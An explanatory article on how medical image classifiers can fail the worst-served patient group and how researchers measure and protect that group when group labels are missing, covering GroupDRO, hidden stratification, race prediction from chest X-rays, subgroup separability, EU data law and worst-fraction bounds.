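# Medical image classifiers that protect the worst-served patient group when group labels are missing

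## Diagnostic classifiers, patient groups and missing labels

A medical image classifier is a program that predicts whether a disease is present from an image, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a skin lesion or a picture of the retina. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of images with known diagnoses. A classifier can be right about most patients and still do badly for one group, such as women, people over sixty or people of one self-reported race. The best-known remedies need a group label for every case, which records the patient group it belongs to, but these labels are often missing. Other methods try to protect the worst-served group without them. Some give extra weight to cases that an earlier classifier got wrong, some sort the images into clusters and treat the clusters as groups, and some predict the patient's attributes from the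 image.

### From image to diagnosis

For each disease, the network produces a single number that can take any value, and the sigmoid function converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The program reports disease when the score is above a chosen threshold. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity on images kept out of training, while others use 0.5.

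Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Accuracy is the share of all cases the classifier gets right, and it makes a classifier look better than it is when disease is uncommon. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 0.87 and its specificity 0.94, but its sensitivity was 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the images showed the condition, so a program that always answered "no" would have been about 85% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging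 the accuracies within each diagnostic class, and for this network it was 0.70.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The cardiomegaly network had an AUC of 0.86, so it ranks patients fairly well, and much of its poor sensitivity comes from where the threshold is set.

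Two groups can have the same AUC but quite different sensitivity and specificity at one shared threshold. In the same test, the AUC was 0.85 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, but sensitivity was 0.43 for White patients and 0.60 for Black patients, and specificity was 0.94 and 0.89. The network detected a larger share of true cases among Black patients but also gave them false alarms more often. Kurian and colleagues describe AUC masking the opposite pattern in earlier radiology benchmarks, where Black patients had lower sensitivity and White patients had more frequent false alarms. The direction of the difference therefore varies between classifiers and datasets.

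### How an average hides a group

Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 900 belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. A classifier correctly classifies 92% of the majority (828 patients) and 65% of the minority (65 patients), so its average accuracy is 893 out of 1,000, or 89.3%. That average looks good and is less than three points below the accuracy for the majority, even though the classifier is wrong about 35% of the minority.

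It could be worse still. The same 89.3% would result if the classifier were right about 893 of the 900 and wrong about every one of the 100. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, turn this into a formula. If a group makes up a share x of the cases, the lowest performance it can have, given the overall figure, is

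lowest possible = 1 − (1 − overall) / x

with zero as the floor. They apply it to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product whose sensitivity averaged 84% over the studies they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients, at a typical 14% of a dataset, could have a sensitivity of zero. Nobody has found that the product behaves like this. The formula gives only what the published averages fail to exclude, and it assumes that a group's share of the diseased patients equals its share of all patients.

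Worst-group accuracy is the direct answer to the problem: compute accuracy separately in each group and report the lowest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write it as

WGA(h) = min over groups g of P( h(X) = Y | group g )

where h(X) is the classifier's answer and Y the true diagnosis. In the example above it is 65%. There is a trap in comparing such figures between papers, since many of them form groups by crossing an attribute with the diagnosis. With sex as the attribute that gives four groups, and accuracy among diseased women is then just sensitivity in women. A worst-group accuracy of that kind is the lowest of several sensitivities and specificities, usually a much harsher number than the lowest accuracy over all women or all men.

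Worst-group AUC is likewise the lowest AUC in any group. *FairREAD* (2024) defines the AUC gap as the largest difference between the AUCs of any two groups. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical imaging, measures both. Measuring only the gap would be risky because making the better-served group worse off, known as levelling down, also narrows it.

Equity-scaled AUC, or ES-AUC, folds overall performance and group differences into one number. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on glaucoma detection, defines it as

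ES-AUC = AUC / ( 1 + Σ |AUC − AUC_g| )

where AUC is the overall value, AUC_g is the value in group g, and the sum runs over all groups. If every group matches the overall AUC, the denominator is 1 and nothing changes. Any departure, upward or downward, lowers the result. Unfortunately the name covers more than one formula. *Fair Distillation* (2024) divides the sum by the number of groups, and *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces it with the standard deviation of the AUC across groups. Suppose the overall AUC is 0.86 and three groups have 0.90, 0.86 and 0.76. The sum version gives 0.75, the averaged version 0.82 and the standard-deviation version 0.81. An ES-AUC from one paper therefore cannot stand beside one from another until the reader has checked the formula, and the sum version also tends to fall as the number of groups rises.

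All of these measures require enough patients in each group. For tuberculosis detection at a prevalence of 10% and a sensitivity near 90%, Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs 139 patients with tuberculosis of each sex, or about 1,400 patients of each sex overall. One study with those characteristics had 1,232 patients in total. They estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small even to compare men with women, which is an easy comparison because the groups are nearly equal in size.

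### Standard training and GroupDRO

Training works on a loss, a number that is large when the score is far from the true diagnosis. Standard training searches for the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all n training cases:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ loss(θ; image, diagnosis)

The papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A group with 10% of the cases contributes about 10% of the terms in that average, so small improvements on the other cases can outweigh large errors in that group. ERM also uses any spurious correlation, a link between an image feature and the diagnosis that holds in the training data but not where the classifier is used.

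GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the target. Where L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training cases in group g, it solves

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

so that only the group with the highest loss counts. Others had proposed the objective earlier. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it work for large networks, with an algorithm that keeps a weight q_g for each group. In the batch form that *CTC-DRO* (2025) sets out, each round runs as follows:

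1. Draw a small batch of training cases, each with its image, its diagnosis and its group.
2. Average the loss within each group, which gives L_g.
3. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(η_q × L_g), where η_q is a small step size. The higher a group's loss, the more its weight grows.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Move the parameters θ one small step in the direction that lowers the weighted sum Σ q_g L_g.

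With two groups at equal weight, losses of 0.2 and 0.9, and η_q = 0.1, one round moves the weights from 0.50 each to about 0.48 and 0.52. If the losses did not change, twenty rounds would raise the worse-served group's weight to 0.80. In the original version, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, each round draws one group at random and then one case from it, but the arithmetic is the same. A cruder algorithm would put all the weight on the worst group at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of that type unstable in some settings, so they change the weights gradually.

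Their experiments used everyday pictures. In one, the network had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Standard training reached 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% in the worst group, and GroupDRO with ordinary settings also got 41.1% in the worst group. A large network can memorise its training set, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves GroupDRO with no worse-performing group to prioritise. They therefore limited memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. After they searched over such settings for both methods, GroupDRO reached 88.9% in the worst group, compared with 47.8% for standard training, but its average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 94.9%. On a second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds against misleading backgrounds,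 GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

### Three places where labels go missing

GroupDRO uses group labels only to compute the loss weights during training. The finished network takes only an image as input, so a clinic that has never recorded patients' race can use it. Missing labels are a harder problem during the classifier's development.

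Without a group label for each training case, developers cannot compute L_g, so they cannot use plain GroupDRO. They also cannot draw equal numbers of cases from each group or weight cases by the rarity of their group. They can still use standard training, or replace the missing label with a proxy or an inferred cohort. A proxy is a guess at the patient's group, made from the image or other available data. An inferred cohort is a set of cases that an algorithm has formed without group labels.

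A developer trains dozens of candidate networks with different penalties, step sizes and stopping points, then picks one by its results on a validation set, images held back for that purpose. If those images lack group labels, the developer can't pick by worst-group accuracy, and picking by average accuracy can lead to a poor choice. Sagawa and colleagues tested four variants of GroupDRO on the waterbird task, and the one with the highest average test accuracy had the lowest worst-group accuracy. The average accuracies were 97.4%, 96.6%, 93.7% and 93.2%, and the corresponding worst-group accuracies were 76.9%, 84.6%, 90.5% and 86.0%.

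The absence of group labels from validation data is easy to overlook, because many methods said to need no group labels avoid them only in training. ProME is a recent example. Its first stage learns from images and class labels alone, but Wang and colleagues then use validation images with group labels to track candidates, refit the network's last layer, tune its settings and choose the final model. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, four of them medical. They found that successful algorithms generally relied on group information for model choice. They also found that choosing the model with the best accuracy in its worst diagnostic class worked surprisingly well as a substitute that needs no group labels. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, that accuracy is the lower of sensitivity and specificity.

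If the hospital does not know a patient's group at deployment, the program cannot take the group as an input or apply a separate threshold to each group. Separate thresholds would otherwise be the obvious fix for the cardiomegaly network above. The hospital also cannot check from its own records whether one group is getting worse results. GroupDRO is unaffected because its trained classifier does not need the patient's group to make a prediction.

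Real projects seldom lack group labels entirely. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) assume a large training set without group information, a much smaller set that has it, and a clinic that records none, which is probably closer to ordinary practice than having all the labels or none. Evaluation also requires some group labels, because worst-group accuracy can't be computed without them. Most trials of label-free methods therefore hide the labels during training and then use them to score the result.

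### Why the labels are missing

Group labels are missing partly for clerical reasons. Li and colleagues point out that patient demographics may never enter the imaging workflow, that hospitals record scanner make inconsistently, and that formal notes on image quality may not exist. Bissoto and colleagues add that collecting such data takes staff time and that privacy limits what a hospital may gather.

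Approved products also come with little published demographic information. A 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues, cited by Bissoto and colleagues, found that fewer than 4% of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% with information on age subgroups, and fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic status. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a review of 692 FDA devices from 1995 to 2023 with consistent figures of 3.6% for race or ethnicity and 0.9% for socioeconomic status. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024, 15.5% reported race or ethnicity and 43.5% reported sex. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found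 that 95.5% of devices gave no demographics for the study population and 91.3% gave no assessment of bias. Because the reviews cover different years and devices, comparing their percentages reveals little about whether reporting has improved.

Studies that describe their patients often don't report how well the product performs in each group. Walston and colleagues looked at 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave some breakdown of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also reported the product's performance in those groups. Eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were somewhat more likely to describe their patients, but the review found no evidence that they were more likely to report results by group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity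 for any product approved in Japan.

These counts cover only public information. A manufacturer may have patients' ages but omit them from the public summary, so an empty summary does not prove that the developer trained without labels. Still, a hospital about to buy the product can't find a worst-group figure in such a summary.

### Subtypes that nobody recorded

Sometimes a relevant group has no label because nobody thought of it as a group. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and clinically distinct kinds of tumour, and a classifier can fail on one of them while its overall performance stays high.

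Their best-known case concerns pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing chest X-ray network and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected these easier cases. The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. This spurious correlation is dangerous because the patients without a drain are those still untreated, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

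They also identify causes other than spurious cues. A hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 had a sensitivity of 0.981 over all fractures, but 0.900 for subtle ones and 0.911 for fractures of the neck of the femur, which were less common. In a dataset of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, where the training labels were often wrong.

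None of these groups appears in a table of age, sex and race. The cardiomegaly results show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Sensitivity differed by two points between men and women, but by 13 points between X-rays taken with the beam entering from the back and those taken with it entering from the front. Even if a hospital had perfect demographic records and ran GroupDRO on all of them, the algorithm would still have no separate weight for patients without a chest drain.

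## What a medical image reveals about the patient's group

When a hospital has no record of a patient's group, a model may be able to guess it from the image. The accuracy of the guess depends on the type of image and the attribute. Chest X-rays are unusually informative, and neural networks can even predict a patient's self-reported race from them.

### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University. The AUC for each race was between 0.97 and 0.99 when the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when they came from a different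 one. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients using other types of image, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan, so the team checked whether the networks could have used more obvious cues. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the recorded diagnoses with 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, still far below the results from the images. However, the AUC was only 0.75 when the team trained on chest X-rays with an equalised distribution of diseases, so differences in disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest. Balancing a dataset also usually shrinks it, which could explain some of the drop.

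The team also could not find the signal in any one part of the image. The networks could usually predict race from a ninth of the X-ray almost as well as from the whole, and they still did better than chance on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. They also predicted race well after the team had filtered out so much of the X-rays' coarse structure that its own radiologists could not tell the images were X-rays.

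### Scanner settings and patient mix

A factor that predicts race poorly on its own can still contribute, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that several factors together might explain part of their result. One candidate is view position, such as whether the X-ray beam enters from the front or the back. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 paper by Lotter, who found that view position is a major contributor to race prediction. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the view carries information about how sick a patient is. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment could still predict race, but that does not rule out view position.

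In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced a confounder. They used echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. A network trained at Stanford predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 there and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. Its AUCs for race were lower, at 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

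They then built datasets that linked race to sex or age to a chosen degree. At a setting of 80%, for example, 80% of White patients were men and 80% of non-White patients were women. As they strengthened the link, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.85, about as high as the network's AUC for sex or age. At that extreme, the network's prediction of race is really a prediction of sex or age. The link hardly changed how well networks predicted sex or age. In a separate test, a simple statistical model given only the patients' other illnesses, and no images, distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62.

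Age and sex seem to matter less in chest X-rays. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) trained a race predictor on CheXpert and tested it on versions of MIMIC-CXR with different patient mixes. The AUC fell from about 0.93 with no skew to 0.87 at a skew of 100%, where every White patient was a woman and every non-White patient was a man. A similar test with age lowered it to 0.85. They conclude that confounders may be the main source of race prediction, but their figures suggest a smaller role for sex and age. The AUC would have changed much more if the network had relied mainly on sex.

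Confounding is a practical problem for a proxy. If a race predictor depends partly on view position, the group it infers to be Black may contain too many X-rays taken from one direction. Differences in view could then cause a difference in diagnostic accuracy between the inferred groups. This is a realistic worry because the cardiomegaly network's sensitivity differed between views. The proxy could also be less accurate at a hospital that takes its X-rays differently.

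### Subgroup separability

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, use the term subgroup separability for how easily a classifier can identify a patient's group from the image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, define it with a standard identity from probability theory:

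p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,a) p(a|x)

Here x is the image, y is the diagnosis, a is a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The terms mean the following:

- p(y|x) is the probability of the diagnosis given only the image, which is what a classifier estimates.
- p(y|x,a) is the probability of the diagnosis given both the image and the group. It differs between groups if similar images mean different things in them, or if doctors label them differently.
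- p(a|x) is the probability that a patient with this image belongs to group a. This is the subgroup separability.

When separability is high, p(a|x) is close to 1 for the patient's true group and close to 0 for the others. Only the true group's term contributes much to the sum, so the network can learn a separate rule for each group. When separability is low, p(a|x) is roughly each group's share of all patients, and the network has to apply the same blend of rules to everyone.

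Suppose patients with a given image have a 0.60 probability of disease in both group A and group B, but the training data wrongly record a quarter of group B's diseased patients as healthy, which lowers B's recorded probability to 0.45. With perfect separability, the network learns 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags only the patient from A. With no separability, and with B making up 30% of patients, both get 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.555, and the network flags both. If B made up 90% of patients, both would get 0.465 and the network would miss both. Comparing the groups would not reveal that error, because it affects them equally.

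To measure separability, Jones and colleagues trained networks to tell two groups apart and averaged the AUC over ten runs:

| Images | Dataset | Groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | PAPILA | Men, women | 0.642 |
| Skin lesions | HAM10000 | Men, women | 0.723 |
| Skin lesions | HAM10000 | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.803 |
| Retinal photographs | PAPILA | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.812 |
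| Skin conditions | Fitzpatrick17k | Lighter skin, darker skin | 0.891 |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.920 |
| Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.930 |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert | White, non-White | 0.936 |
| Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | White, non-White | 0.951 |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert | Men, women | 0.980 |
| Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | Men, women | 0.986 |

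Across the datasets, the easiest attribute to predict was sex from chest X-rays, and the hardest was sex from retinal photographs. The retinal result is uncertain because PAPILA has only 420 images from 210 patients and the AUC varied considerably between runs. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted sex from retinal photographs, so the low AUC may reflect the small dataset more than the retina itself. Each separability measurement describes one network trained on one dataset, and a network trained on more data might separate the groups better.

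### What happens when one group's diagnoses are wrong

Jones and colleagues then tested how separability affects the harm from wrong diagnostic labels. For each row of the table, they randomly relabelled 25% of one group's diseased training cases as healthy. Depending on the row, that group was women, patients aged 60 and over, non-White patients or people with darker skin. They trained ten disease classifiers on the falsified labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them on data with the original labels.

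Where separability was below 0.9, neither group had a statistically significant fall in accuracy. Above 0.9, the group with falsified labels lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy also fell significantly for men. Jones and colleagues suggest that the network had learned separate rules for men and women, so it had fewer cases to learn each one from.

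They also froze each trained classifier and retrained only its last layer to predict the patient's group. Classifiers trained on falsified labels had encoded more group information when the groups were more separable. Classifiers trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between separability and encoded group information. Networks therefore seem to pick up group information when it helps them reproduce biased labels.

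The experiment's results fit the theory but don't isolate separability as the cause, because every row above 0.9 involves chest X-rays, and disease is much more common in those datasets. About 91% of the images of women in CheXpert have a disease label, compared with 12% in HAM10000. Falsifying a quarter of these labels changes about 23% of all the women's labels in CheXpert but only 3% in HAM10000, so a classifier had far more accuracy to lose in CheXpert. The datasets stayed in mostly the same order when Jones and colleagues varied the share of falsified labels, but this does not remove the difference in how common disease is.

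Jones and colleagues could measure the harm only because they had not altered the test labels. A hospital usually takes its training and test labels from the same records, so errors in those records also make the measured accuracy wrong. Suppose 100 women have a disease but the records show it for only 75. A classifier that flags exactly those 75 has a measured sensitivity of 100% and a true sensitivity of 75%. A better classifier that flags all 100 also has a measured sensitivity of 100%, but it appears to raise 25 false alarms. Even with perfect group labels, choosing by worst-group accuracy could then favour the worse classifier, and GroupDRO would push the network towards the wrong disease labels. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their "clean" labels may already contain some underdiagnosis, and they ask for datasets in which several people have labelled each image.

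### Should a classifier encode group information?

One proposed remedy is to require that a diagnostic network not encode the patient's group, in the hope that a network without this information cannot discriminate. A network encodes the group if another model can predict it better than chance from the network's embedding of an image, which is the list of numbers the network uses to represent that image.

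Some evidence supports the concern. According to MIT's account of a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper led by Yuzhe Yang and Haoran Zhang, the models that predicted demographics best had the largest fairness gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a general-purpose chest X-ray model underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients in five datasets. The model's results differed more between groups than those of board-certified radiologists, and it encoded more demographic information than the radiologists could detect. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes another such model whose disease-related features differed between men and women and between Asian and Black patients. These associations do not establish that the encoded information caused the errors.

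Networks trained only to diagnose disease can encode much less about race than networks trained to predict it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network on MIMIC-CXR, froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.64, compared with about 0.98 for the networks that Gichoya and colleagues had trained to predict race. On CheXpert, the AUC for race was 0.62. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered it to 0.59 and barely changed diagnostic AUC. Masking everything outside the lungs lowered it to 0.57, but also lowered diagnostic AUC from 0.74 to 0.70.

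The same experiment gives little support to the idea that encoding less race information reduces disparities. On CheXpert, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between races was 0.078 with ordinary images, 0.068 with cropping and 0.079 with masking, which removed the most race information.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that removing group information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If embeddings have the same distribution in every group, the classifier must flag the same share of patients in every group, even when the disease is more common in one of them. That would be absurd for breast cancer, which is much more common in women than in men. They cite Zhao and Gordon's result that such a classifier's error rates in two groups must add up to at least the difference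 in prevalence. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the error rates must total at least 20 percentage points.

A weaker rule requires equal distributions only among patients with the same diagnosis. It allows for differences in prevalence but not for differences in severity or image quality. If breast tissue obscures more of the chest X-ray in one group, a good classifier should be less certain about patients in that group, but the rule forbids this.

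Petersen and colleagues also point out that encoding a group is different from using it. A network that represents only signs of disease will still encode the group to some extent if the disease is more common in one group. They suggest that a network might learn a gradual version of a trait, limited to what matters for the diagnosis, which could suit mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than a fixed category does. They call this view highly idealised and accept that milder penalties on group information may be useful.

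Jones and Glocker prove that removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. Removal is effective if it takes out something that standard training would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps everything useful for the diagnosis at test time. The proof assumes that standard training encodes only information that helps to predict the training labels. Any group information it encodes is therefore also useful on test data from the same distribution, and removing it loses something useful. Removal can help only if the link between group and diagnosis disappears at test time.

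They also tested this favourable case, with biased training data and unbiased test data. When separability was high, removing group information helped the disadvantaged group without harming the other. When separability was low, it made results substantially worse for both. Removal is therefore best suited to chest X-rays with a known bias in the training data, and poorly suited to images that reveal little about the group. Even for chest X-rays it may be hard to do, since Gichoya and colleagues found race information almost everywhere they looked. Removal also offers little help when group labels are missing, because it usually requires them during training.

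### Inferring race or sex from a scan

Predicting a patient's race from a scan creates a sensitive record that may be new and that the patient may not have agreed to. The prediction can also be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see people with how they see themselves. They left out Hispanic patients, because the datasets recorded them differently, and Native American patients, because there were too few. A predictor that offers only "Asian", "Black" and "White" would put these patients in a category they may not identify with. Duffy and colleagues warn that careless discussion of race prediction could also spread the false idea that races are biologically distinct.

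Errors in inferring a patient's group are a particular problem when the group is small. Black patients make up about 5% of CheXpert. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 patients, 480 of them Black, a proxy that is right for 95% of Black patients and 95% of everyone else would correctly identify 456 Black patients. It would also label 476 others as Black, so more than half of the inferred group would be mislabeled. If a diagnostic classifier is 70% accurate for Black patients and 90% accurate for the rest, its accuracy in the inferred Black group would be about 80%. The 20-point gap would look like a 10-point gap, even if the proxy's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. Mathematical bounds can put a limit on how far such errors distort a comparison, and a calibrated predictor such as CAPRA gives each guess a probability that should match how often such guesses are right.

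The argument for inferring groups is that a hospital cannot measure a disparity between groups it cannot identify, and that measuring half of a gap is more informative than measuring none of it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend audits by race, sex and age, and want datasets to include self-reported race where possible. That is a better argument for asking patients than for guessing from their scans. Guessing is easier to defend for old collections when researchers can no longer ask the patients, provided that they use the guesses only for group totals and never add them to a patient's record.

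EU law treats data on racial or ethnic origin and health as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. Sex and age are not special categories. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provided a ground for using special-category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has widened that ground. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026.

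The legal ground now covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so it can apply to a hospital that uses a classifier as well as to the company that built it. The European Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but legislators restored the requirement that it be strictly necessary. The rule is in a new Article 4a, which allows such processing on an exceptional basis, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EU data protection authorities had raised concerns about this use of sensitive data in January 2026, Mondaq reports.

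Developers would have a harder time arguing that predicting race from scans is strictly necessary if they could find and correct the same failure with inferred cohorts, which don't require guessing anyone's race.

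## What can be proved without true group labels

Without group labels, developers can still prove limits on how badly a classifier performs on any group. Each proof replaces the labels with an assumption: that every group has a minimum size, that groups coincide with clusters of similar images, or that a proxy for the group label is rarely wrong. The proofs are short and correct, but some of the assumptions fail in real data, and even a true limit can allow very bad results.

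### Protecting every group above a minimum size

Suppose nobody knows who belongs to which group, but every group that matters makes up at least a share α of the n training cases. Rank the cases by loss and take the αn cases at the top. Their average loss is at least as high as that of any group, as Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, point out:

average loss in any group ≤ average of the αn highest losses

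The proof takes two steps:

1. Let a group have m cases, with m at least αn. No m cases have a higher average loss than the m cases at the top of the ranking, so the group's average can't exceed theirs.
2. Cutting the top m cases down to the top αn removes the lowest losses among them, which raises the average or leaves it unchanged.

Worst-fraction optimisation trains the network to lower this bound. In each round it ranks the cases by their current loss and changes the network's parameters to lower the average of the αn highest losses. The resulting limit covers every group that makes up at least a share α of the cases, including groups that nobody has thought of. If patients with a pneumothorax but no chest drain make up at least that share, they have the same protection as women or people over sixty.

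The guarantee can be very weak. If a classifier misclassifies 8% of 1,000 patients and α is 10%, the worst 100 cases contain all 80 errors and 20 correct answers, so their error rate is 80%. This proves only that no group of 100 or more patients has an error rate above 80%. The formula that Walston and colleagues apply to published averages gives the same result, a lowest possible accuracy of 20%.

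If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the worst-fraction error is the overall error divided by α, as long as the overall error is below α. The classifier with the best average accuracy then also has the best bound, so worst-fraction optimisation adds nothing to standard training. It makes a difference only because networks train on graded losses, most commonly cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. A hesitant mistake that gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, while a confident one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Worst-fraction optimisation therefore acts mostly on confident mistakes.

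Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) proved an earlier version of the guarantee in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They minimise the highest average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set chi-squared divergence of the original. This divergence is the average squared difference between a case's relative weight and 1, and its limit is (1/α − 1)². Restricting the data to one group is also a reweighting, which multiplies the weights of the group's members by at most 1/α and sets all others to zero. This reweighting is within the limit if α is at most one half, so the highest average loss over the reweightings is at least as high as the worst-served group's average loss.

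Li and colleagues prove that this bound is never tighter than the worst-fraction bound. In the example it is useless, because it only limits the error rate to 100%. With α at 10%, the limit on the distance is 81, and the reweighting that keeps only the classifier's 80 errors is within that limit, at 11.5. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose for right-or-wrong losses for this reason.

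With graded losses, the bound is tight when members of a group have similar losses and the groups differ from one another. If each of 100 minority patients has a loss of 0.9 and each of 900 majority patients has a loss of 0.1, the worst tenth is the minority and the bound equals its loss. But suppose 100 of the majority patients are hard cases with a loss of 2.0. The worst tenth then contains only majority patients, so training concentrates on them even though the majority's average loss, 0.31, is much lower than the minority's. This could easily happen with medical images, since hard cases such as subtle fractures and early tumours can occur in any group.

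Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on an autocomplete system. Among crowd workers typing tweets in African-American English, it raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. But they call it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the cases it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. The same objection applies equally to diagnosis, although they don't list it.

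The method also requires a value for α. *Alpha and Prejudice* suggests finding one by randomised response, a survey technique that estimates a group's share while keeping each person's answer deniable. Each patient secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully whether they belong to the group, and on heads they flip again and let the second coin decide. Group members answer "yes" three quarters of the time and everyone else one quarter of the time, so the expected share of "yes" answers β is

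β = ¼(1 − α) + ¾α, which gives α = 2β − ½

If 30% answer "yes", the estimated share is 10%. Doubling β also doubles its sampling error. With 1,000 patients, the 95% margin is nearly 6 percentage points, so the true share could be between about 4% and 16%.

### Wrong labels and coin flips

Cases with the wrong diagnosis on record can make up much of the worst fraction. Suppose the records are wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients. A classifier that diagnosed everyone correctly would appear to make 50 errors, and with α at 10% these would fill half of the worst 100 cases. Half of the cases that worst-fraction optimisation trains on would then teach the network wrong diagnoses. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-loss cases created by noise or tampering can look like a minority group, and they leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. *Alpha and Prejudice*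 tries to remove outliers using each case's gradient, the direction in which that case pushes the network's parameters.

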